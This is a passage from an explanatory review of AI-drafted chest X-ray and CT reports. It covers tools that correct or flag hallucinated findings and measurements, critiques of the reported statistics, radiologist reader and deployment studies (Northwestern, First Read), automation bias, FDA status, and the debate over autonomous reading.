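| A finding in the draft is absent from the image | Change it to absent |
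| A finding the draft denies is present | Change it to present, without a location |
| The predicted truth and location contradict each other | None |

With a perfect checker, these rules would change "The heart is normal in size" in the sample draft to say the heart is enlarged. They would delete the wrong side from "There is a small left pleural effusion" without inserting the correct one, leaving "There is a small pleural effusion", which is true but less useful. They also don't cover severity, measurements or findings the draft omits.

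The rule for locations may be far too strict. Read literally, it deletes a location unless the checker's box and the box implied by the draft overlap by at least 99%. The checker's boxes overlap the correct ones by only about half, so the rule would delete many correct locations.

The paper reports that correction improves "report quality", meaning similarity to the reference, by 17% to 30%. The 17% is the average gain over four datasets in RQ, a score for findings and locations. The 30% is roughly the mean of four average relative gains on one dataset: 13.5% on RadGraph F1, 27% on RQ, 32.5% on a measure of sentence similarity, and 48.2% on BLEU. But the paper gives the RQ gain on that dataset as 27% in one table and 13.5% in another, while the scores themselves imply about 24.5%.

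The 2024 paper had reported gains of about 40% on BLEU, CheXbert and RadGraph F1. For drafts by the model XrayGPT, RadGraph F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.57 with the earlier method but only to 0.45 with the newer one. The newer paper doesn't explain the difference. Neither study had radiologists compare the drafts before and after correction.

### Replacing invented measurements

A draft can state that a breathing tube ends 2.3 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, even though the model never measured the distance. In *FactCheXcker*, Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a tool that replaces such numbers. They tested it on endotracheal tubes, the breathing tubes that connect patients to a ventilator. These tubes accounted for 78% of the measurements in drafts by 11 models, and a badly placed one can deprive a patient of oxygen.

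1. A language model finds the measurement in the draft and writes a query: "measure the distance between the endotracheal tube and the carina".
2. It writes a short program to answer the query, using ready-made functions such as "exists", "find" and "distance".
3. The program runs one image model to check whether there is a tube and another to locate its tip and the carina. If these are 300 pixels apart and each pixel represents 0.14 mm, the distance is 4.2 cm.
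4. The tool replaces 2.3 cm with 4.2 cm, or deletes the mention if it finds no tube. A fixed rule counts 3 to 7 cm as correct placement, because the language model couldn't reliably compare a number with a threshold.

In this example, the original number could have led staff to move a tube that was already in the right place.

Across the 11 models, the average error fell from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm, a reduction of 57.5%. (The paper calls this a 135% improvement because it divides the reduction by the new error instead of the old one.) The least accurate models improved most. GPT-4V's error fell from 2.35 cm to 0.39 cm, while RaDialog's fell only from 0.99 cm to 0.86 cm and RadFM's rose from 0.65 cm to 1.04 cm. The model that locates the tip and the carina has an average error of 0.94 cm, so it can do little to improve a generator that is already about that accurate. Even an error of 0.8 cm can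 matter. If a tube is 3.5 cm above the carina, the tool might measure 2.7 cm and wrongly report that the tube needs moving.

The model that checks for tubes found 99% of them, but only 57% of the X-rays it flagged had one. It therefore rarely deletes a real tube but leaves many invented ones in the draft. The tool runs only when the draft mentions a tube. When Heiman and colleagues ran it on every image, it caught more omissions but added many false mentions of tubes.

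Measurement can also help with other findings, such as an enlarged heart. *CARE-X* (2026) describes tools that divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest. The heart counts as enlarged at a ratio of 0.50 or more if the X-rays passed through the patient from back to front, and 0.55 or more if they passed from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger. A heart 15 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide has a ratio of 0.54, so it counts as enlarged in the first view and normal in the second.

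### CheXPoT and the effect of "No Finding"

*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) tested a correction system that covers a wider range of findings. The system breaks a draft into simple claims, such as "pleural effusion exists". An image classifier then decides whether each of the 14 CheXbert labels applies to the X-ray. A language model writes code that compares the claims with the classifier's results, and another rewrites the draft. The process takes about nine seconds and costs less than one cent per report.

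The researchers used CheXPoT on MedGemma's drafts for 4,145 X-rays from CheXpert Plus, the Stanford collection. Precision rose from 19.2% to 46.8% and F1 from 23.0% to 49.4%. But 3,210 of the 5,852 positive labels in the reference data were "No Finding", the label for a report without abnormalities. MedGemma rarely wrote such reports, but CheXPoT could produce them by removing every abnormality from a draft, so much of the gain came from recognizing normal X-rays. The last three rows of the table exclude "No Finding" and are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's results for each label.

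| | MedGemma | With CheXPoT |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all labels | 19.2% | 46.8% |
| Recall, all labels | 28.5% | 52.4% |
| F1, all labels | 23.0% | 49.4% |
| Precision, without "No Finding" | 15% | 22% |
| Recall, without "No Finding" | 45% | 34% |
| F1, without "No Finding" | 22% | 27% |

Replacing every draft with "Normal chest X-ray" would have scored even better on all 14 labels, with a precision of 77% and an F1 of 64%, without finding any disease.

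MedGemma's low starting scores have several likely causes. The researchers used a small version of the model, with 4 billion parameters, and didn't train it on these reports. About 2,900 of its drafts reported tubes or other devices, but the reference labels listed them for only 630. Errors in the reference labels may also have lowered the scores. Even MAIRA-2 started with an F1 of 21.0%, far below its scores on MIMIC-CXR. Guo, Ansari and Youssef took the labels from the findings sections of the reports, but Chambon and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the reports in this collection have one. The researchers don't explain how they handled the others. If the software labeled a missing section "No Finding", many true statements would have counted as false.

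CheXPoT also checks less than its 14 labels might suggest. The classifier marks a point in the image for each label, but in the paper's example, eight labels, including enlarged heart and fracture, share one point near a corner. The system dropped a question about whether a chest tube was on the right because it had no answer. In MedGemma's drafts, the researchers found only 56 mentions of conditions outside the 14 labels, but that count doesn't include details such as side, severity or change over time.

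### Trading one error for another

Deleting a partly wrong sentence can replace the error with an omission. If a checker removes "There is a small left pleural effusion" because the effusion is on the right, the report no longer mentions the effusion. ConRad's filtered reports, described earlier, lost much of their content this way.

In the CheXPoT results, the corrected drafts had about 3,800 fewer false findings but also about 300 fewer true ones, excluding "No Finding". False reports of pneumothorax fell from about 340 to 28, but correct ones also fell, from 32 to 15, among the 101 patients labeled as having one. Correct reports of pleural effusion fell from 196 to 99 among the 444 patients labeled as having it. The paper's abstract states that neither precision nor F1 fell significantly for any label, but it doesn't mention recall.

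Deletion did even worse in Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023), *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports*. The researchers took 198 AI drafts, removed every sentence that a classifier labelled false, and compared the results with the reference reports. Sixty drafts became more similar to the reference, 55 stayed the same and 83 became less similar. The paper reports an improvement of 16% because its formula, (60 + 55 − 83) / 198, counts unchanged drafts as gains. Counting them as neither gains nor losses gives −12%.

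Adding missing findings to a draft can also add false ones. *Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns when image classifiers and measurements should change a draft chest CT report. For one report generator, the system raised F1 over 18 abnormalities from 46.2% to 57.7%. In the reports that changed, GREEN's evaluator counted fewer missing findings (3.01 per report, down from 3.32) but more false ones (1.71, up from 1.22). False findings increased by more than missing ones decreased, and the average GREEN score fell slightly.

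### When the checker is wrong too

A checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from the generator's. If a generator often mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a pneumothorax, a checker trained on the same X-rays and reports may have learned the same confusion and confirm the error. For this reason, Liang and colleagues used classifiers built on different image encoders from the one in their report generators. Separate encoders don't fully solve the problem, because models trained on radiologists' reports can still learn the same omissions and habits.

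Another weakness of training on artificial errors is that a checker can learn to find them from the text alone, while real hallucinations don't necessarily leave clues there. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, which presents the checker RAD-LINTER, first tested its approach on errors inserted into report text. A model that read only the report still found most of them, with an F1 of 90.5%.

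The developers then built a test that required using both the report and the image classifier's scores. They paired each report once with scores that matched it and once with scores that didn't, so a checker that ignored either source would be right only half the time. RAD-LINTER was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. But the test measures agreement with the classifier, which can be wrong about the patient, and it included no cases of pneumothorax.

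A fixed list of findings also leaves the meaning of a missing entry unclear. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, had one model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray and another judge report sentences from the checklist alone. They tested negative statements, such as "no pleural effusion", that agreed with the report labels but concerned a finding missing from the checklist. Eight checking models accepted between 1% and 97% of these. Entering missing findings as absent raised acceptance to at least 97% for all but one model, but those models then also accepted about 90% or more of the negative statements that contradicted the labels.

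### Deleting, rewriting or flagging

A system can try to rewrite a doubtful sentence instead of deleting it. *CogRad* (2026) describes a verifier that scores each sentence against the image and sends low-scoring ones back to the writing model, up to twice. Rewriting can preserve more information than deletion, but the new sentence can also be wrong, and a radiologist who sees only the final text won't know that an earlier version scored poorly.

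Flagging keeps the original sentence and shows that the classifier disagrees with it. RAD-LINTER is meant to do this by naming the finding and showing the classifier's score. It can also flag a possible omission when the classifier gives a finding a high score but the report doesn't mention it. The researchers haven't tested whether the flags help clinicians correct reports. A system can also withhold a whole draft when the checker disagrees with it. *Quality Control for Radiology Report Generation Models via Auxiliary Auditing Components* (2024) does this with a separate image classifier for each of five diseases.

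Suppose a set of drafts contains 80 true findings and 20 false ones, and the checker correctly classifies 90% of each. It will flag 18 false findings and 8 true ones. Automatically deleting the flagged findings would remove the 8 true ones. If a radiologist reviewed them instead, they would have to check 26 findings but could keep those 8. Either way, the other two false findings would stay in the drafts.

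Flagging therefore seems the better default when a radiologist will review the draft. Automatic edits are easier to justify when the error doesn't depend on reading the image, such as a comparison with a prior exam that the model never received. They may also be reasonable for measurements if the tool is clearly more accurate than the generator. In either case, the system should keep the original wording and record the reason for each change, as Liang and colleagues do, so that the radiologist can reverse it.

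## Testing drafts with radiologists

A radiologist normally reviews a draft before it enters the patient's record, so safety depends mostly on the report the radiologist signs. A draft with several errors does no direct harm if the radiologist corrects them all, but one false sentence in an otherwise accurate draft can harm a patient if the radiologist misses it. Comparing drafts with reference reports can't show whether radiologists catch the errors.

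### Ratings, reader studies and routine use

In a blinded rating study, radiologists check reports against the images without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Tanno and colleagues ran this kind of study on Flamingo-CXR. Radiologists also rated drafts in the CLARITY study, and three clinicians did so in the smaller ConRad evaluation.

Ratings show how good a draft is before anyone edits it, and they can reveal large differences between generators. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Stanford thoracic radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong cites a study in which thoracic radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI-written chest X-ray reports without changes. She also cites her own comparison of four models, in which acceptability ranged from 28% to 67% and the hallucination rate from 5% to 55%. A good rating for one generator is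 therefore weak evidence about another. Ratings also don't show whether a busy radiologist would notice the errors.

In a reader study, radiologists report a set of exams with and without drafts. The researchers choose the exams, so they can include many rare findings and establish the right answers in advance. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) had seven radiologists each read 50 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis to test software that detects 63 findings and drafts preliminary text. They studied agreement on the findings, the readers' confidence and how mentally demanding the work felt. Confidence and mental demand show what working with drafts is like, but a radiologist can feel more confident without being more accurate.

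A prospective study follows radiologists as they use drafts for real patients, with the usual interruptions and time pressure. Its main weaknesses are that serious findings are rare and that nobody knows the right answer for most exams. Before showing radiologists any output, a hospital can run the system in shadow mode. The system processes incoming exams but its results stay hidden, and researchers later compare them with the signed reports.

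Whichever design researchers choose, several outcomes are worth recording, because each can mislead by itself:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Significant errors in the signed report | Blinded radiologists check it against the image | Reviewers disagree, so each report needs more than one |
| Missed findings | Compare the report with a CT scan, later exams or an expert panel | Reviewers who use only the X-ray may miss the same finding |
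| Draft errors that remain after review | Compare the draft, the signed report and the image | The hospital must save the original draft |
| Reading time | Use the reporting software's logs | Faster reading can mean less checking |
| Edits | Count the words that differ between draft and signed report | One changed word can matter more than twenty others |

### Drafts in a 12-hospital system

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied drafts in routine care at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system, from November 2023 to April 2024. Northwestern had developed the model itself, and several of the researchers reported patents or patent applications.

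The model had about 211 million parameters, far fewer than MAIRA-2, but it could draft reports for X-rays of any part of the body. It received the current images, one earlier exam, the reason for the exam and the radiologist's name. It produced a draft in a median of three seconds, and radiologists could load the draft through a template in their usual reporting software.

The researchers compared reporting times for 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft and 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the model. About 82% were chest X-rays. The average time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%). The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. The paper reports a total saving of over 63 hours, but multiplying the average saving by the number of X-rays gives about 98. Reporting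 times didn't change over the same period for radiologists who didn't use the model, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is unlikely to explain the saving.

The comparison may also be biased because radiologists chose when to load a draft, while the earlier exams were consecutive. If radiologists used drafts mainly for simple exams, those exams would have taken less time even if the drafts saved no time. The two sets had a similar mix of body parts but could still have differed in difficulty. Randomly assigning exams to a draft or no draft would solve this problem.

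For the median chest X-ray, radiologists added, deleted or replaced words equal to 31% of the draft's length, or about 16 words in a 50-word draft. For other X-rays, the median was 63%. Hong argues in the RSNA article that revising a report can be as burdensome as writing one from scratch. The time savings suggest that drafts can help even when they need many edits, although the lack of random assignment makes this less certain.

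The number of edits a radiologist makes to a draft is poor evidence of its safety. Correcting "left" to "right" can fix a serious error, but in a 50-word draft it changes only 2% of the words. A draft with no edits may have been accurate, or the radiologist may have signed it too quickly to notice an error.

### Did the signed reports stay as accurate?

Huang and colleagues had radiologists rate the quality of 800 signed reports, half of them written with a draft. The raters didn't know which reports had been written with a draft, and they didn't review their own. A report scored 4 if it described all findings appropriately, 3 if the rater disagreed only with noncritical findings, 2 if the rater disagreed with critical ones, and 1 if the rater disagreed with most of the report. Reports written with and without a draft didn't differ significantly in these scores (p = 0.41), in the quality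 of the writing (p = 0.06), or in how often raters identified omissions or extraneous content.

A sample of 800 is too small to rule out a clinically important change. The raters gave the same accuracy score to only 61.4% of reports, which makes a small difference even harder to detect. To show that drafts don't make reports worse, researchers would need to decide in advance how large an increase in errors they would tolerate, then collect enough reports to rule out a larger one.

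The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add to reports after signing them. They found 16 among the unassisted reports and 17 among the assisted ones, about 0.1% of each group. Radiologists write an addendum only if someone notices the error, so this count probably misses most errors.

A bigger limitation is that the main study included too few rare emergencies to show whether a draft that fails to mention a pneumothorax makes a radiologist more likely to miss it. In a separate test, the researchers ran a system in shadow mode that searched the model's drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax needing urgent attention. Radiologists' signed reports identified 33 such cases among 97,651 X-rays, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, the 11,980 assisted X-rays in the main study would include only about four.

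The system caught 24 of the 33 cases, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 85%. The drafts for the other nine stated there was no significant pneumothorax, though the radiologists had described eight of the nine pneumothoraces as small, suspected or uncertain. Of the 78 X-rays the system flagged, 56 had a pneumothorax according to the signed report. Because those reports were the standard for comparison, a case that both the radiologist and the model missed wouldn't be counted as an error for either.

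The system's flag was available a median of 24 seconds after the exam, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax because the preliminary reading missed it, then called the patient back six hours later. An early alert might have prevented the discharge, but the study didn't show alerts to clinicians, so it couldn't test whether they improve care.

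### CT drafts and the First Read results

Drafts could save more time on CT, where reports take longer to write. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a follow-up by Huang's group using CT scans of all body parts from January to April 2025. The group compared assisted reports with earlier unassisted reports by the same radiologists and estimated that drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report. The addendum rate didn't differ. Radiologists again chose when to use the drafts, so the time saved could partly reflect which scans they chose.

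The results for First Read, Aidoc's drafting system, are more favorable on accuracy. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), Aidoc released preliminary results on November 30 from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray exams. Independent subspecialist radiologists reviewed reports without knowing which ones the original radiologist had written with First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, in which one radiologist rates another's reading.

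| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed, chest X-ray | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Reviewer agreed, CT | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy, chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy, CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |

The company says significant discrepancies fell by 31% for chest X-rays and 45% for CT. In absolute terms, that is about one fewer discrepancy for every 67 chest X-rays and one fewer for every 50 CT scans. This is still a meaningful improvement if First Read caused it.

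These results don't necessarily conflict with those from Northwestern. A standard approximation gives the number of reports needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A study would need about 2,700 reports per group to detect a drop in the error rate from 4.8% without drafts to 3.3% with them. The Northwestern reviewers rated 200 chest X-ray reports in each group, where these rates would produce about ten errors without drafts and seven with them. A study of that size would usually miss the improvement Aidoc reports, or a similar increase in errors.

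Even among reports written without AI, reviewers in the First Read study found significant discrepancies in more than 4%, while radiologists at Northwestern added corrective addenda to only about 0.1% of reports. The hospitals and definitions differ, but a gap that large suggests that most errors never lead to an addendum.

Blinding the reviewers prevents them from favoring First Read, but it doesn't make the two groups of exams comparable. If the assisted radiologists were more experienced, or used First Read on easier exams, their reports would have had fewer discrepancies even without it. The strongest design would randomly assign each radiologist's exams to be read with or without First Read. Aidoc also has a commercial interest in the outcome, so a randomized trial by an independent group would be more convincing.

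The combined discrepancy rates also don't separate false findings from missed ones, so the total could fall even if First Read introduced some false findings while reducing missed ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it carefully enough. Aidoc (2026) lists it among the known risks of AI in reporting. A radiologist may leave a false finding in the report because the draft mentions it, or miss a real one because the draft omits it.

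Researchers can test whether radiologists catch errors in AI drafts by planting errors and checking whether they remain in the signed reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot study with this design. Three radiologists wrote reports by editing either a standard template or a simulated AI draft from GPT-4. The researchers put one to three errors into the drafts for half of the cases.

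With planted errors, researchers know exactly what each radiologist should have caught. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which can come from something in the image that misleads the radiologist too. Radiologists who find errors in half of the drafts may also be more alert than those who have just approved 50 correct ones in a row. Huang and colleagues note that earlier research found substantial variation in how radiologists respond to AI assistance, and three readers are too few to show how much they differ.

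A reader study should also include exams without a draft, because radiologists make errors without AI too. Suppose a study finds these detection rates for lung nodules:

| What the radiologist receives | Nodules reported |
|---|---|
| No draft | 80% |
| A draft that mentions the nodule | 92% |
| A draft that omits the nodule | 65% |

The overall effect depends on a, the share of nodules that the generator includes in its drafts:

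Detection with drafts = 0.92a + 0.65(1 − a)

This equals the unassisted rate of 80% when a is about 0.56. A generator that includes 70% of nodules would raise detection to 84%, while one that includes 40% would lower it to 76%. The same generator could therefore improve detection of one finding and worsen detection of another. The models in HalluCXR, for example, missed most cases of pneumothorax, so their drafts would make its detection worse if radiologists responded to them as they do to drafts about nodules in this example.

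Tracking radiologists' eye movements could help explain why they miss a finding such as a nodule. If they never look at it, the draft may have ended their search too early, but if they look at it and dismiss it, the draft may have influenced their judgment. Showing radiologists the image before the draft might help with both problems, but it would probably reduce the time saved.

### Confidence flags still need a trial

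Highlighting doubtful sentences may reduce automation bias, but none of the studies discussed here, including those of ConRad and RAD-LINTER, tested whether it leads to fewer errors in signed reports.

Flags could make radiologists more likely to miss unflagged errors, because they may take the absence of a flag as a sign that a sentence is correct. Suppose the drafts contain 100 false sentences and radiologists catch 70 of them without flags. RadFlag flagged 28% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences, so a similar tool would flag 28 of the 100. If radiologists then catch 27 of those 28, but their detection rate for the other 72 falls from 70% to 60%, they catch 43 of the 72. That makes 70 in total, the same number as without flags.

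A useful trial would compare radiologists given no draft, a plain draft, or a draft with low-confidence sentences flagged. It would count the remaining errors separately for flagged sentences, unflagged sentences, and findings missing from the draft, which have no sentence to flag. A fourth group could receive the same number of flags on randomly chosen sentences. If random flags worked just as well, the benefit would come from making radiologists slow down, not from the confidence score.

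### Where regulation stands

In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation. Harrison.ai, which makes the Harrison.Rad models, received one in November. The designation is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. It gives a company more contact with FDA reviewers during development and priority when it applies to sell the device.

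A product with a designation still needs FDA clearance or approval, for which the company must show that the product is safe and effective enough to sell for its intended use. Aidoc said in June that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved First Read and that it was for investigational use only. Imaging Technology News still described it as investigational when the new results came out at the end of November.

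First Read analyzes chest X-rays broadly, but the FDA designation covers only four life-threatening findings, so it doesn't mean the FDA has endorsed every sentence First Read can write. The favorable CT results also don't apply directly to the product Aidoc described in June, which is for chest X-rays.

Aidoc says First Read has the same underlying architecture as the company's FDA-cleared triage software for abdominal CT, but clearance for one function doesn't extend to another. Triage software moves urgent scans up the reading list, so a false alarm mostly affects the order in which radiologists read, whereas a false sentence in a draft can end up in the patient's record. The drafting software therefore needs its own evidence, including data on how radiologists edit its output.

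The Northwestern study shows that a hospital can use drafts in patient care before a commercial product has clearance. Radiologists there used a model their own institution had developed, and an ethics board approved the study. Huang and colleagues suggest that further testing of their pneumothorax alerts could help lead to regulatory approval.

Testing also has to continue after a system goes into use. Large academic hospitals may have staff who can save drafts, compare them with signed reports and arrange blinded reviews, but smaller practices may not. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Hall (2026) interviews the radiologist Nina Kottler about whether private practices can monitor AI effectively.

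### Should AI read chest X-rays without a radiologist?

At the RSNA's 2025 meeting, two radiologists debated whether AI should interpret chest X-rays by itself. Warren Gefter of Penn Medicine argued that current models aren't accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha of the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania argued that they can do it. He reasoned that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them no longer requires a medical degree or training in radiology. In an informal reader poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4% agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

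Jha's premise seems too broad. A Northwestern patient with a large pneumothorax went home because of how someone had read an X-ray and returned because a radiologist read it again, so the X-ray clearly affected that patient's diagnosis and treatment. But the case also supports part of Jha's conclusion, because the first human reader missed a finding that the AI system identified.

Hong mostly sides with Gefter in the RSNA article. Hong estimates from several studies that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements, and expects the technology to solve this problem soon. For now, Hong sees AI as a "strong co-pilot" and argues that autonomous reading would require zero hallucinations, consistent findings and a clear legal framework. There is no settled way to assign responsibility when AI misses a finding and no radiologist has signed the report.

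Reviewers in the Flamingo-CXR and CLARITY studies found errors in human-written reports too, so radiologists don't meet a standard of zero hallucinations if the term covers any false statement. It would be more practical to require that unedited AI reports contain at most as many significant errors as signed human reports, both overall and for each urgent finding. Researchers could test this by having blinded radiologists check both kinds of report against the images and later exams.

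The studies of assisted reporting can't settle whether AI can read autonomously, because a radiologist was responsible for every report. The article cites the Northwestern time savings as evidence that AI can improve efficiency, but notes that the study didn't test autonomous reading. Radiologists in that study also edited the drafts extensively, so the final reports were quite different from the AI's drafts.

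Northwestern's shadow test comes closer, since it compared the AI drafts with radiologists' reports before anyone could act on the drafts. If the drafts had gone out unreviewed, they would have ruled out a significant pneumothorax in nine of the 33 patients with an urgent, unexpected one. They would also have reported a pneumothorax in another 22 patients whose radiologist's report didn't confirm it. The radiologists could have been wrong in some of these cases, but they had considered all nine missed cases important enough to call the clinical team.
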